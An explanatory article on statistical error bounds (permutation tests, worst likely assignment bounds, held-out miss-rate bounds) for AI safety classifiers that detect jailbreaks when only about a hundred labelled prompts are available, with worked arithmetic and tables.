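# Permutation-based error bounds for safety classifiers trained on few labelled examples

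## Small labelled sets, permutation tests and what a guarantee says

A safety classifier, or detector, is a program that marks a prompt, a response or a whole conversation as harmful or harmless. Developers put detectors around language models to stop dangerous requests, especially jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's own refusals. They also want to know how many mistakes to expect from a detector on prompts that nobody has labelled yet. This is routine to estimate with thousands of labelled examples but harder with a hundred. The methods that still give a guarantee at that size assume that chance alone determined which prompts were labelled.

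Suppose a team has 100 labelled prompts, 20 of them harmful, and a detector that gets all 100 right. If the team trained the detector on those same prompts, the perfect score means almost nothing, since a classifier with enough features to work with can fit any labels on a set that small. If the team kept the prompts out of training, the score is real evidence, but how much evidence depends on which mistakes matter. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the detector passes as harmless. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it marks as harmful. The overall error lumps the two together, and if h is the share of harmful cases, then

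overall error = h × miss rate + (1 − h) × false-alarm rate.

A detector that passes every prompt would get the team's 80 harmless prompts right and the 20 harmful ones wrong, giving it an overall error of 20% and a miss rate of 100%. A limit on overall error therefore sets only a weak limit on the miss rate, and the rarer harmful prompts are, the weaker that limit becomes. On the team's mix, a detector with an overall error of 5% could miss up to 25% of harmful prompts. Where harmful prompts make up 3% of the traffic, it could miss all of them.

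The problem also affects serious detectors. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors to recognise responses that comply with a malicious request. The best one caught 87.6% of the harmful cases in a test set of 6,998, and 74.9% of the cases it flagged were harmful. Because only 3.56% of the test set was harmful, these figures imply a low overall error of about 1.5%, even though the detector missed 12.4% of the harmful cases.

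### Why harmful examples are scarce

That study also shows how rare harmful responses can be. About half of its roughly 6,000 prompts were labelled malicious, but when seven open-weight models answered them all, a language model judge found only 1,535 harmful responses among 41,944, or 3.66%. At that rate, a random sample of 100 responses would contain three or four harmful ones. Two human annotators who read the same 1,050 responses also disagreed about which were harmful, with one marking 161 and the other 103.

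A team can instead collect harmful cases on purpose through red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weak points. This is slow against a well-defended target. In the tests behind *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of detectors that guard against jailbreaks, the organisers offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak report, and participants put in an estimated 4,720 hours. The time needed varies widely with the target. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes two systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many requests on one, and more than seven hours on the other. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI had found no such jailbreak for less than an estimated $14,000 on the two best-defended models it tested.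 A successful attack is also easy to reword, so a red-team set can fill up with variants of a few tricks. Twenty prompts from one attack family, meaning one strategy, template or author, may carry little more information than a single prompt.

Collecting labelled examples can also harm the people who do it. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) points to research on moderators who review child sexual abuse material, some of whom develop symptoms resembling post-traumatic stress at levels comparable to emergency responders. Red-teamers have to write harmful material as well as read it, and psychologists have studied them much less. Real traffic is another source of examples, but privacy rules can prevent its use. *CorrectGuard* (2026), a method for estimating how often a detector is right, used 13 public datasets because it had no labelled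 production data.

So people use small sets. To rebuild an existing detector that works from a model's internal states, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) needed, for each model, 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered. It could find only 88 refused harmful requests for one of the models.

### Exchangeability

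A team can learn about prompts nobody has looked at from a hundred labelled ones if it chooses which to label at random. Suppose it shuffles 400 prompts, labels the first 100 and leaves the other 300 unlabelled. Those 300 are its working cases, the particular new prompts on which it wants to limit the detector's errors. Since any prompt could have landed in either group, the labelled group is a fair sample of all 400, whatever the prompts are about and however the detector works.

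The formal name for this is exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence of random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if reordering it in any way leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Informally, every order was equally likely. Independent draws from a fixed source meet the definition, but independence is not required. For example, cards dealt from one shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because once the ace of spades has been dealt, no other card can be the ace of spades.

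Suppose the team fixes its detector before the deal, and the detector would be wrong on 40 of the 400 cards, an overall error of 10%. The team would see a perfect score only if all 40 of those cards landed face down. Under the assumption, the chance of that is about five in a million, so a perfect score is very strong evidence against an overall error of 10%.

The same counting gives a much weaker bound on the miss rate. Suppose there are 80 harmful examples, 20 labelled and 60 unlabelled, and the detector would miss 8 of the 80, again 10%. The chance that all 8 are unlabelled, so that the team sees no misses, is about 9%. The bound is weaker because only 20 of the team's 100 labelled examples are harmful, and the other 80 provide evidence about overall error but not about misses.

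Exchangeability is a weak assumption by statistical standards, but it often fails in safety work. Attackers who learn what a detector blocks will write something else, so next month's jailbreaks may not be exchangeable with this month's. A milder failure occurs when a team deliberately collects harmful prompts. If its set is 20% harmful and its traffic is 1% harmful, the two are not exchangeable as wholes. The 20 harmful prompts might still be exchangeable with the harmful prompts in the traffic, though, which would be enough for a statement about the miss rate.

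### The permutation test

The oldest use of the idea is to test whether a detector has learned anything at all, which is a more modest question than how often it will be wrong. Mukherjee, Golland and Panchenko (2003) worked out a version for trained classifiers in *Permutation Tests for Classification*. They had in mind brain scans and gene-expression data, with thousands of measurements on each of a few dozen patients. The team with 100 prompts would use the test as follows.

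1. Train a detector on part of the labelled set and record its error on the rest, repeating over many splits and averaging (cross-validation).
2. Shuffle the labels among the 100 prompts. There are still 20 "harmful" labels, but they now sit on prompts picked at random.
3. Train again from scratch on the shuffled labels, with the same procedure, and record the error.
4. Repeat the shuffling and retraining many times. Mukherjee and colleagues did it 10,000 times.
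5. Count the shuffles that gave an error as low as the real labels did, or lower. Add one to this count, add one to the number of shuffles, and divide. The result is the p-value.

The "add one" terms, which Mukherjee and colleagues leave out, count the real labelling as one more member of the collection, and they make the proof short. Under the null hypothesis, the labels have nothing to do with the prompts, so the real labelling is a random ordering like the M shuffles. It is equally likely to take any rank among the M + 1 orderings, and the chance that it ranks among the k best is at most k/(M + 1). So when there is nothing to learn, a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time. The proof requires no assumption about the distribution of prompts.

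The formula also sets a minimum p-value, which for 20 shuffles is 1/21, or about 0.048, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes of its own control experiment. The team cannot run every shuffle, since there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to place 20 harmful labels on 100 prompts, but a random sample of shuffles preserves the guarantee.

The p-value is informative only if error is measured on prompts not used for training. A flexible classifier fits shuffled labels as easily as real ones, so its training error would be zero in both cases and the p-value would always be 1.

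Researchers still use permutation tests to check safety classifiers. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts whether text is unsafe from the way a language model routes it through its internal components. With the original labels, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.875. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe example scores above a randomly chosen safe one, and guessing gives 0.5. Over 99 shuffles of the labels, the average AUROC was 0.501 and the highest was 0.523, so the p-value was 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 shuffles. The classifier therefore picks up a signal, but because another classifier supplied the original labels, that signal is strictly agreement with the other classifier, including its mistakes.

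### Why a small p-value does not bound the error

A low p-value is evidence that a detector does better than chance, but it doesn't measure how accurate the detector is. On 100 cases, half of them harmful, a detector that gets 60 right is wrong 40% of the time. Its result is still significant by the usual standard, because someone tossing a coin for each case would do at least that well with probability 0.028. With more data, the p-value can be lower even when the error rate is higher. A detector that gets 550 of 1,000 balanced cases right has a p-value of about 0.0009 and an error rate of 45%.

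The problem can be even worse for misses. In the earlier set with 20 harmful prompts, a detector that marks seven prompts as harmful, six of them correctly, misses the other 14 harmful prompts. Its overall error is still only 15%. If we shuffle the labels and keep those seven marks fixed, the chance of an error this low is about 0.0002.

Mukherjee and colleagues saw the same thing in real data. They trained classifiers to tell 50 patients with Alzheimer-type dementia from 50 healthy people by the thickness of the cortex. With 50 training examples, the error was 30% when they tested on 10 people at a time, 29% on 20 and 29% on 40. The p-values were 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03. The accuracy barely changed, but the result became significant because the test set grew. Across their studies, ranking classifiers by p-value could even put them in the wrong order. A classifier that separated tumours from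 normal tissue, with 280 samples, had an error of 16% and a p-value of about one in a million. Another that read brain activity, with 30 samples, had an error under 1% and a p-value of 0.007.

None of this counts against their proposal, because they offered the test as "a weaker guarantee" than an error bound, for use when the standard bounds are too loose to be informative. They also warned that a significant result can come with an inaccurate estimate of the true error.

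Hsing, Attoor and Dougherty (2003), in *Relation Between Permutation-Test P Values and Classifier Error Estimates*, were more critical. Using both analysis and simulation, they found that the p-value is very nearly a function of the estimated error. It is hard to recover the error from the p-value, because the function rises very slowly over the range where most p-values fall, so a wide span of errors maps to almost the same p-value. They concluded that shuffling labels adds no information about accuracy beyond the error estimate. A fixed relation between error and p-value can only be expected for a fixed design. In the cortex study the size of the test set changed, so finding three p-values for one error does not contradict their result. Hsing and colleagues seem right on the narrow question of how often the detector will be wrong, since for that purpose the p-value is a less precise version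 of the error estimate the team already has.

Shuffling labels can still reveal what the error estimate misses, provided the shuffle matches how the data were generated. In *Beyond Perfect Scores*, Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026) shuffled labels between whole groups of examples rather than between single examples. In one trial they gave images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then tried other ways of splitting the ten digits. The network scored about 99% with the original split, but the p-value was above 0.9 because it did just as well with almost any split. It had learned to recognise the ten digits and memorise the label for each.

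A detector trained on a few attack families could do the same thing with templates. It would then have a low error on further prompts from those families but might not be able to recognise harm in general. Here a large p-value goes with a small error, the reverse of the coin-tossing case. Shuffling by group makes the test coarse. In another of their comparisons, between two resistant and three susceptible strains of a bacterium, only ten assignments of labels exist, so no p-value could fall below 0.1. The same limit would apply to prompts from two attack families and three harmless sources.

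A small p-value is evidence only against the hypothesis that labels and prompts are unrelated, whereas bounding the error requires evidence against every hypothesis under which the error is large. Worst likely assignment bounds adapt permutation tests to provide that evidence. They test each possible labelling of the working cases and take the highest error among the labellings that the test does not reject.

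### Four questions for any guarantee

Anyone offered a guarantee about a detector needs to ask which error it limits, on which cases, with what failure probability, and whether it is an average or a high-confidence guarantee.

The team's 20% example shows that a ceiling on overall error may be useless as a ceiling on misses. A bound might cover 300 particular prompts in a queue, all future prompts from the same source, or only the harmful ones among them. Very few bounds of this type cover prompts from an attacker who has changed methods. The failure probability, δ, is the largest allowed chance that the stated bound is wrong. With δ = 5%, the procedure gives a false ceiling for at most one in twenty of the labelled sets the team might have drawn.

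Suppose the detector gives each prompt a score, and the team built it without using the 20 harmful prompts. The team now sets the cut-off at the lowest score among those 20, so a new harmful prompt gets through only if it scores lower than all of them. If the 21 prompts are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance of a miss is at most 1/21, or 4.8%. This figure is an average over all the sets of 20 that the team might have drawn, and the chance of a miss with the set it did draw may be higher or lower. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) likewise says that a 95% prediction method justifies odds of 19 to 1 before anyone sees the data, but that afterwards "we may want to withdraw the offer".

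A high-confidence guarantee applies to the particular labelled set a team has, and it holds for all but a fraction δ of the sets the team could have drawn. If the 20 harmful prompts are independent draws from a large source and no two scores are equal, the probability that the team's cut-off has a true miss rate above m is (1 − m)²⁰. This is 36% for m = 5% and 12% for m = 10%. To keep the failure probability down to 5%, the team can guarantee only that the miss rate is below 14%. Guaranteeing a miss rate below 5% with the same failure probability would require 59 harmful prompts.

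## Bounding errors by testing every possible labelling of the new cases

The 20 harmful prompts used to set the cut-off cannot also train the detector, and a team with so few would rather train on all of them. *An Error Bound Based on a Worst Likely Assignment* (Bax and Callejas, 2008) presents an error bound that lets a team train on every labelled prompt. It covers the detector's errors on one batch of unlabelled prompts, called the working cases.

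Nobody knows the correct labels of the working cases, but there are finitely many ways to label them. Some labellings would make the working cases look very unlike the labelled ones, which should rarely happen if the team chose at random which cases to label. The worst likely assignment bound uses a permutation test to discard such labellings.

### The procedure

Suppose there are t labelled cases and w working cases. Each working case has two possible labels, so there are 2^w possible labellings. The team tests them one at a time.

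1. Give the working cases the labels in question, so that all t + w cases now have a label.
2. Compute a score for the actual split, meaning the division into the t cases that the team labelled and the w that it did not. A high score should mean that the working cases fit badly with the labelled ones. The obvious choice is to train a detector on the t cases and count its errors on the other w.
3. Compute the same score for other splits of the same t + w cases, each with t cases on one side and w on the other.
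4. Find the share of splits, including the actual one, that score at least as high as the actual split. If this share is δ or less, reject the labelling.
5. If the labelling survives, compare it with the detector's own verdicts on the working cases and record the error.

Let a be a labelling, S a split, S* the actual split and h the score. The test keeps a labelling a if the share of splits S with h(a, S) ≥ h(a, S*) is greater than δ. The bound is the highest error among the labellings kept.

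Suppose, for example, that a team fixed a detector in advance and has 19 labelled cases, all of which the detector gets right, and two working cases. δ is 5%, and the score is the number of errors on the working side. There are 210 ways to pick two cases out of 21, and four possible labellings of the working cases to test.

- The labelling that agrees with the detector on both working cases contains no errors, so every split scores zero. The share is 100%, the labelling survives, and the team records an error of zero.
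- Two labellings disagree with the detector on one case. That case is on the working side in 20 of the 210 splits, or 9.5%. Both labellings survive, and the team records one error.
- The last labelling disagrees on both cases. Only the actual split puts both on the working side, so the share is 1/210, about 0.5%, and the test rejects it.

The bound is therefore one error in the two new cases, or 50%. With 38 correct labelled cases instead of 19, the share for a single error would be 2/40, exactly 5%, and the bound would drop to zero.

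### Why the bound holds

One of the 2^w labellings is correct, and the proof only has to follow that one.

1. Once the correct labels are in place, the team has t + w correctly labelled cases and nothing else. If the cases are exchangeable, every split of them was equally likely to be the actual one.
2. Call a split extreme if the share of splits scoring at least as high as it does is δ or less. Suppose there are N splits in all, and look at the lowest-scoring extreme one. Every extreme split scores at least as high as this one, and by definition at most δN splits do. So there are at most δN extreme splits.
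3. The actual split is therefore extreme with probability at most δ, and the test rejects the correct labelling only when it is.
4. If the correct labelling survives, the detector's true error is among the recorded errors, so the highest recorded error is at least as large.

The team runs 2^w tests without correcting for their number. No correction is needed because only one of the labellings is true, and rejecting any other does no harm.

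Bax and Callejas assume that examples are drawn independently from one source, but the argument uses only the equal chances in step 1. A team can create these by choosing at random which prompts in a pool to label. For any pool, at most a share δ of the possible choices lead to a false bound, so the team gets a high-confidence guarantee, but only for the unlabelled prompts in that pool.

The proof also places no condition on how the team built the detector, and uses it only when the team records errors. Bax and Callejas therefore suggest using a simple classifier that takes little compute to decide which labellings to keep, then taking the highest error of a more complex classifier over those labellings. The team could even have tuned the complex classifier by hand on the labelled prompts.

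If computing a score involves retraining the detector, the retraining has to repeat every step that used the labels. If someone chose the settings after looking at the 100 labelled prompts and the team keeps those settings for every split, the actual split is treated differently from the others and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Choosing a score

Any score gives a valid bound. Bax and Callejas point out that even rejecting each labelling at random with probability δ would give a valid bound, but a poor one, because it would be no more likely to reject labellings under which the detector makes many errors than to reject the correct one. A good score makes the test more likely to reject those labellings.

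Error after retraining directly measures the quantity being bounded, but it requires training a new detector for every split of every labelling. Bax and Callejas avoid this retraining with scores based on leave-one-out errors. A case counts as a leave-one-out error if its label differs from that of the closest other case under some measure of distance. For prompts, this could be the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a language model. The score is the number of leave-one-out errors on the working side of the split.

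With this score, the team doesn't have to go through the splits at all. Moving a case from one side to the other changes neither its label nor its closest neighbour, so the total number of leave-one-out errors, m, is the same for every split. The share of splits with exactly j of them on the working side follows the hypergeometric formula, the same arithmetic that gives the odds of a hand of cards:

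share = C(m, j) × C(t + w − m, w − j) / C(t + w, w),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose there are 100 labelled and ten working cases, and a labelling produces four leave-one-out errors. If two of the four are working cases, the share of splits with two or more on the working side is 4.1%, so the test rejects the labelling at δ = 5%. If only one is, the share is 32% and the labelling survives.

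One wrong label can weaken this score by creating errors elsewhere. If a working case with the wrong label is the closest neighbour of several labelled cases, they become leave-one-out errors too. The errors then no longer cluster among the working cases, so the test may not reject the labelling. Bax and Callejas therefore tried a stricter count, which includes a case only if its two closest neighbours both have a different label from it. This helps when the classes are well separated and there are few working cases. As the number of working cases grows, they start to become one another's neighbours and the advantage fades.

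Bax (2015), in *Improved Error Bounds Based on Worst Likely Assignments*, takes more neighbours into account. For each case on the working side, he ranks the cases on the labelled side by distance. A disagreement with the closest adds 1 to the total score, a disagreement with the next closest adds α, one with the third closest adds α², and so on, for a weight α between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5 and the three closest labelled neighbours of a prompt are harmful, harmful and harmless, in that order. Labelling the prompt harmless adds 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 from those three neighbours, while labelling it harmful adds only 0.25. Working cases never count as neighbours of each other, so two wrong labels can't lower the score by agreeing.

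Setting α to zero counts only the closest neighbour, so the score becomes the error of a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the closest labelled one. In Bax's trials, setting α to 0.5 tightened the bound where the classes were well separated and loosened it on a hard medical dataset. A team must choose α before it sees the results. If it tries ten values and reports the lowest bound, the correct labelling can be rejected in any of ten tests, and the failure probability could be as high as 10δ.

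For a single working case, the procedure is a form of conformal prediction, which returns the set of labels that a permutation test does not reject. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, prove that any method of producing such sets that is valid for all exchangeable data must amount to a permutation test. They also show that the sets are smallest on average when the score is the inverse of the label's probability given the input. A labelling should therefore look strange to the extent that its labels are improbable for those prompts. Bax's weighted count of disagreeing neighbours roughly estimates this improbability. However, the theorem concerns the size of the set for one case, so it supports his score but does not show that it is the best one for a batch.

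### How few errors 100 labelled cases can certify

For scores that count errors, a simple rule gives the bound in the best case. Suppose the detector is right on all t labelled cases, and a labelling makes it wrong on k of the w working cases. Suppose also that a wrong label causes an error only at its own case, whether that case is labelled or working. This always holds for a detector fixed in advance, but it holds for leave-one-out errors only if wrong labels don't affect neighbouring cases.

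There are then k errors among t + w cases, and the actual split has all of them on the working side. No split can score higher, so the share that matters is the share that does equally well. Choosing which k of the t + w positions the errors occupy, there are C(t + w, k) possibilities, of which C(w, k) lie entirely on the working side. The share is therefore

C(w, k) / C(t + w, k).

The test rejects every labelling with k errors if this is δ or less. The following arithmetic uses 100 labelled cases, δ = 5% and three batch sizes.

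- With 5 working cases, one error has a share of 5/105, or 4.8%. The test rejects it, so the team can certify zero errors.
- With 10 working cases, one error has a share of 10/110, or 9.1%, and survives. Two errors have a share of 45/5,995, or 0.75%. The team can certify at most one error.
- With 100 working cases, four errors have a share of 6.1% and five have a share of 3.0%. The team can certify at most four.

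If the detector gets some of the labelled cases wrong, the hypergeometric formula gives the corresponding bound. The table shows how much one such mistake weakens the bound for a detector fixed in advance.

| Working cases | Most errors, if all 100 labelled cases are right | Most errors, if 99 of the 100 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 (0%) | 1 (20%) |
| 10 | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| 20 | 1 (5%) | 2 (10%) |
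| 100 | 4 (4%) | 6 (6%) |
| 300 | 10 (3.3%) | 15 (5%) |

Certifying zero errors requires w/(t + w) ≤ 5%, which means at least 19 correctly classified labelled cases for each working case, or 5,700 for a batch of 300. With 100 labelled cases, all classified correctly, the certified error rate levels off at about 3% as the batch grows.

A better score would not improve these figures. Suppose the detector is wrong on exactly one prompt in a pool of 110. In one split out of 11, that prompt is among the ten working cases, and the detector is right on all 100 labelled ones. A method that certified zero errors whenever all the labelled cases were correct would therefore be wrong in 9.1% of splits, more than the 5% allowed.

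The rule also follows from a more general result in *Batch Predictive Inference* (Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban, 2024). If the scoring function is fixed using separate data and no scores tie, every way of interleaving the working scores with the labelled ones is equally likely. The chance that the k worst scores all belong to working cases is then C(w, k)/C(t + w, k).

The bounds so far cover overall error, but the surviving labellings can also bound the miss rate. The correct labelling is among them with probability at least 1 − δ, so the maximum of any quantity over the survivors bounds its true value with at least that probability. Suppose the team's detector, which classified all 100 labelled prompts correctly, marks 60 of the 300 working prompts as harmful. In the worst surviving labelling, all 60 are harmful and the detector missed ten others, which gives a bound on the miss rate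 of 10 out of 70, or 14%.

This works only because the detector marked so many prompts. If it had marked fewer than ten, one of the remaining labellings would have made every marked prompt a false alarm and every harmful prompt a miss, so the bound on the miss rate would have been 100%. This usually happens when harmful prompts are rare.

### Sampling the splits

There are about 47 trillion ways to pick ten working cases out of 110, so a team that retrains its detector for each split can test only a sample of them. Bax and Callejas draw n splits at random, add the actual split and rank it among all n + 1. The guarantee still holds, as it does with sampled shuffles of the labels.

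The count must include the actual split, just as the shuffles had to include the real labelling. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) warns that tests that use random permutations naively can reject far too often, and that including the original arrangement can make them exact.

Replacing the random sample with a convenient fixed list can also make the test reject too often. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with four independent random numbers from the same source, where the score is the sum of the first two. The test compares the actual order with two rearrangements that each swap the first pair with the second, so both have the sum of the last two numbers as their score. Half the time the actual order scores higher than both and has a share of 1/3, so a test that should reject at most a third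 of the time rejects half the time. Ramdas and colleagues repair such tests by drawing one rearrangement from the list at random and undoing it before applying the others. Bax's 2015 proof uses the same method.

Some fixed lists of splits are safe but can be too short. Bax and Callejas suggest cutting 100 labelled cases into ten blocks of ten and treating the ten working cases as an eleventh block. Each block was equally likely to be the unlabelled one, and there are only 11 splits to compute. But no share can then be lower than 1/11, or 9.1%, so at δ = 5% the test can't reject any labelling and the bound is 100%. Lee and colleagues make the same objection to this kind of partitioning, which needs at least 190 labelled cases for ten working cases at δ = 5%.

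Sampling also adds noise, which matters when a share is close to δ. With five working cases, a one-error labelling has a true share of 4.8%, but in a sample of 1,000 splits the estimated share is at or below 5%, so that the labelling fails, only about 60% of the time. All five one-error labellings have to fail before the team can certify zero errors, and if it draws a new sample for each, that happens in fewer than one run in ten. The bound is valid either way, but with an exact count the team would certify zero errors every time.

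### Ties and the random draw

The procedure so far treats a split that ties with the actual one as if it had scored higher. This keeps the bound valid but makes it looser than necessary, because error counts are whole numbers and so ties are common. Bax and Callejas also describe random tie-breaking, which gives the actual split a random place among the splits with the same score.

In the earlier example, the classifier is correct on all 100 labelled cases and there are ten working cases. Under a labelling with one error, the actual split is among the 9.1% of splits that tie for first place. Random tie-breaking puts it in the top 5%, so that the test rejects the labelling, with probability 5/9.1, or 55%. Bax and Callejas describe this random draw as part of the test of each labelling. With ten separate draws, the test would reject all ten one-error labellings only about once in 400 runs,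 so the team would gain almost nothing. The proof also allows a single draw for all labellings, because it concerns only the correct labelling. The team would then certify zero errors 55% of the time and at most one error otherwise.

It is odd for a safety guarantee to depend on such a draw, because two teams with the same prompts, labels and detector could publish different bounds. *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability* (Kabaila, 2013) reviews this objection for the simpler problem of estimating a single proportion, along with the complaint that the draw has nothing to do with the question. Kabaila adds a third objection, which seems the most serious here. Many statisticians hold that an inference should take as given any random quantity that carries no information about the unknown, and the draw is such a quantity.

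The 5% failure probability is an average over lucky and unlucky draws. Suppose the pool of 110 prompts, made up of 100 labelled cases and ten working cases, contains one error. On a lucky draw, the team certifies zero errors whenever it sees 100 correct labelled cases, and it is wrong in 9.1% of splits. On an unlucky draw, it certifies at most one error and is never wrong. Once the team knows that its draw was lucky, the failure probability is 9.1%. Ramdas and colleagues similarly warn that their repaired tests are valid only on average over the random rearrangement.

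Random draws are also open to abuse, because a team can keep redrawing until it gets the answer it wants. Kabaila asks whether a public register would reduce this problem, with a reputable organisation issuing each project one numbered draw and listing it permanently. He also discusses a method by Korn that takes the randomness from the order of the data, so that everyone with the same data gets the same interval. However, the method has many equally good versions, and he doubts that statisticians could agree on one.

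Another option is to report all possible outcomes of the draw at once. *FRCI* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, computes "fuzzy" confidence intervals, which keep many of the good properties of randomised ones without requiring a draw. For the ten working cases, this approach would give one error a weight of 0.45, because a one-error labelling survives 45% of draws, and would give two or more errors a weight of zero.

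For a safety claim, it is simpler to count every tie against the actual split. In this example, that adds one possible error in ten to the bound, but anyone with the data can check the result. If the team has to sample splits, it can fix the random seed in advance and use enough splits that another seed would be unlikely to change the bound.

### The cost of computing the bound

For a detector fixed in advance, the computation is trivial because every labelling with the same number of errors gives the same share, so the 2^w labellings reduce to w + 1 cases. Statisticians have found a similar reduction for randomised trials with yes-or-no outcomes, where each patient's outcome under the other treatment is unknown. According to *Fast Algorithms for Exact Confidence Intervals in Randomized Experiments with Binary Outcomes* (2026), a search over 2^n ways to fill in the missing outcomes can be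 reduced to one over roughly n⁴ combinations of counts. Lee and colleagues give fast methods for averages and quantiles of a batch, but they prove that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm for it is known or expected.

The computation becomes very heavy when the score requires retraining, because with n sampled splits per labelling, the team has to train about 2^w × n detectors.

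- For 10 working cases and 1,000 splits, this is about a million retrainings. At a millisecond each, which is plausible for a small classifier on stored features, they take 17 minutes.
- For 20 working cases, it is about a billion, or 12 days.
- For 30 working cases, it is about a trillion, or 34 years.

If each run of fine-tuning a language model took an hour, the million retrainings for ten working cases would occupy one machine for over a century. Bax and Callejas used nearest-neighbour classifiers, which need almost no training. Their largest trials had 200 labelled cases and 15 working cases, and each took about a minute on a desktop computer of the time.

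Testing the labellings in order of decreasing error saves a little work, since the team can stop at the first labelling it cannot reject. But a good bound still requires rejecting almost all of them. To certify at most one error in ten cases, the team must reject 1,013 of the 1,024 labellings. The shortcut is more useful for finding out quickly that a bound will be poor.

Another way to reduce the computation is to divide the working cases into groups, bound the errors in each group separately and add up the results. Bax notes that this gives looser bounds, and the counting rule shows how much looser they can be. Suppose the team divides 100 working cases into ten groups of ten. To keep the overall failure probability at 5%, each group gets a δ of 0.5%. Two errors in a group have a share of 0.75%, so they can no longer be ruled out, and the team can certify only that each group has at most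 two errors, or 20 in all. Testing the 100 cases together would have given a bound of four. Grouping does reduce the number of labellings to test from 2^100 to about 10,000.

One-nearest-neighbour classifiers avoid this problem. With the leave-one-out score, whether the test rejects a labelling depends only on the number of leave-one-out errors among the labelled cases (i) and the number among the working cases (j). Bax and Callejas therefore look for the highest error that any labelling with a given i and j can produce.

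The algorithm draws an arrow to each case from its closest neighbour. Once ties in distance are broken, the arrows can't form a loop of more than two cases, and removing one arrow from each two-case loop leaves a collection of trees. The algorithm works from the tips of the trees towards the roots. At each case, it combines the results from the branches and keeps the highest error for every pair (i, j). The hypergeometric formula then determines which pairs survive, and the bound is the highest error among them.

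The running time grows as t²w²(t + w). For 100 labelled and 100 working cases, that is about 20 billion steps, which a computer can manage, whereas the working cases have 2^100, or about 10³⁰, possible labellings. The method combines poorly with random tie-breaking because it stores only the highest error for each pair. If a random draw rejects the labelling that produced that error, the method has no next-highest error to use. Bax and Callejas describe a version that keeps all the candidates but needs more storage.

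Extending the shortcut to other classifiers was still an open problem when Bax wrote in 2015. A team could instead use a nearest-neighbour classifier on embeddings of its prompts as its detector. The bound would then take little computation, but the detector might be worse than the one the team would otherwise deploy.

### A permutation bound for a whole class of classifiers

The worst likely assignment bound applies to one detector and one batch. *Permutation Complexity Bound on Out-Sample Error* (Magdon-Ismail, 2010) uses permutations to give a much broader guarantee. It covers all future cases from the same source and every classifier in a chosen class at once, so it holds for whichever classifier the team picks after looking at the data. The paper also answers a question Golland and co-authors raised in 2005 about whether permutation statistics are directly linked to the error on new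 cases.

The central quantity, permutation complexity, measures how well the class can fit shuffled labels. Code harmful as +1 and harmless as −1. Shuffle the labels among the n labelled cases, find the classifier in the class whose verdicts correlate best with them, and record the average product of verdict and label. The permutation complexity is the mean of this figure over all shuffles. A class that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

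error on new cases ≤ error on labelled cases + permutation complexity + 13 × √(ln(6/δ) / 2n).

For 100 labelled cases and δ = 5%, the last term alone is about 2.0. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative at that size for every class of classifiers. The term falls below 1 only at about 400 cases and below 0.1 at about 40,000. Magdon-Ismail also proves that a single random shuffle is enough to estimate the complexity when n is large, and reports that a related estimate worked well in practice for choosing between models. Choosing between models is less demanding because the large constant is the same for every model and doesn't affect the comparison.

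Rare harmful cases make the bound even worse, because permutation complexity is biased when the labels are severely unbalanced, as Magdon-Ismail notes. If 20 of 100 prompts are harmful, a classifier that calls everything harmless agrees with 80 labels and disagrees with 20 under every shuffle, for an average product of 0.6. Any class that contains this classifier therefore has a complexity of at least 0.6, however many prompts the team collects in the same proportion.

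## Bounds on the miss rate of a detector fixed in advance

A team can get a far tighter guarantee, covering all future harmful requests from one source, if it doesn't use its labelled harmful prompts to build the detector. It could license a detector from another company or train one on public data, and use its own prompts only to measure the miss rate. Chance then affects only which harmful prompts the team drew, so the calculation is short.

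### The held-out bound

Suppose the detector misses a share m of the harmful requests from some source, and the team draws n of those requests independently. The detector catches each one with probability 1 − m, so it catches all n with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. After a result with no misses, the team can rule out any miss rate that would have made such a result less likely than δ. The highest rate left is the held-out bound:

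miss rate ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

If the detector misses k of the n cases, the bound is the largest miss rate m at which the chance of k or fewer misses is at least δ. *Hold-out Risk Bounds for Classifier Performance Evaluation* (Shah and Shanian, 2009) states the bound in this form and credits a 2005 tutorial by John Langford. The bound is false only when k is so low that, at the true miss rate, k or fewer misses would occur with probability below δ. The chance of getting such a low k is itself below δ, so the bound is false with probability below δ.

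The table gives the bound at δ = 5%.

| Labelled harmful cases | Bound on the miss rate, no misses | Bound on the miss rate, one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 27.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

With no misses, the bound is close to 3/n except when n is very small. To certify a miss rate of at most 5%, a team needs 59 harmful cases if the detector catches them all, and 93 if it misses one.

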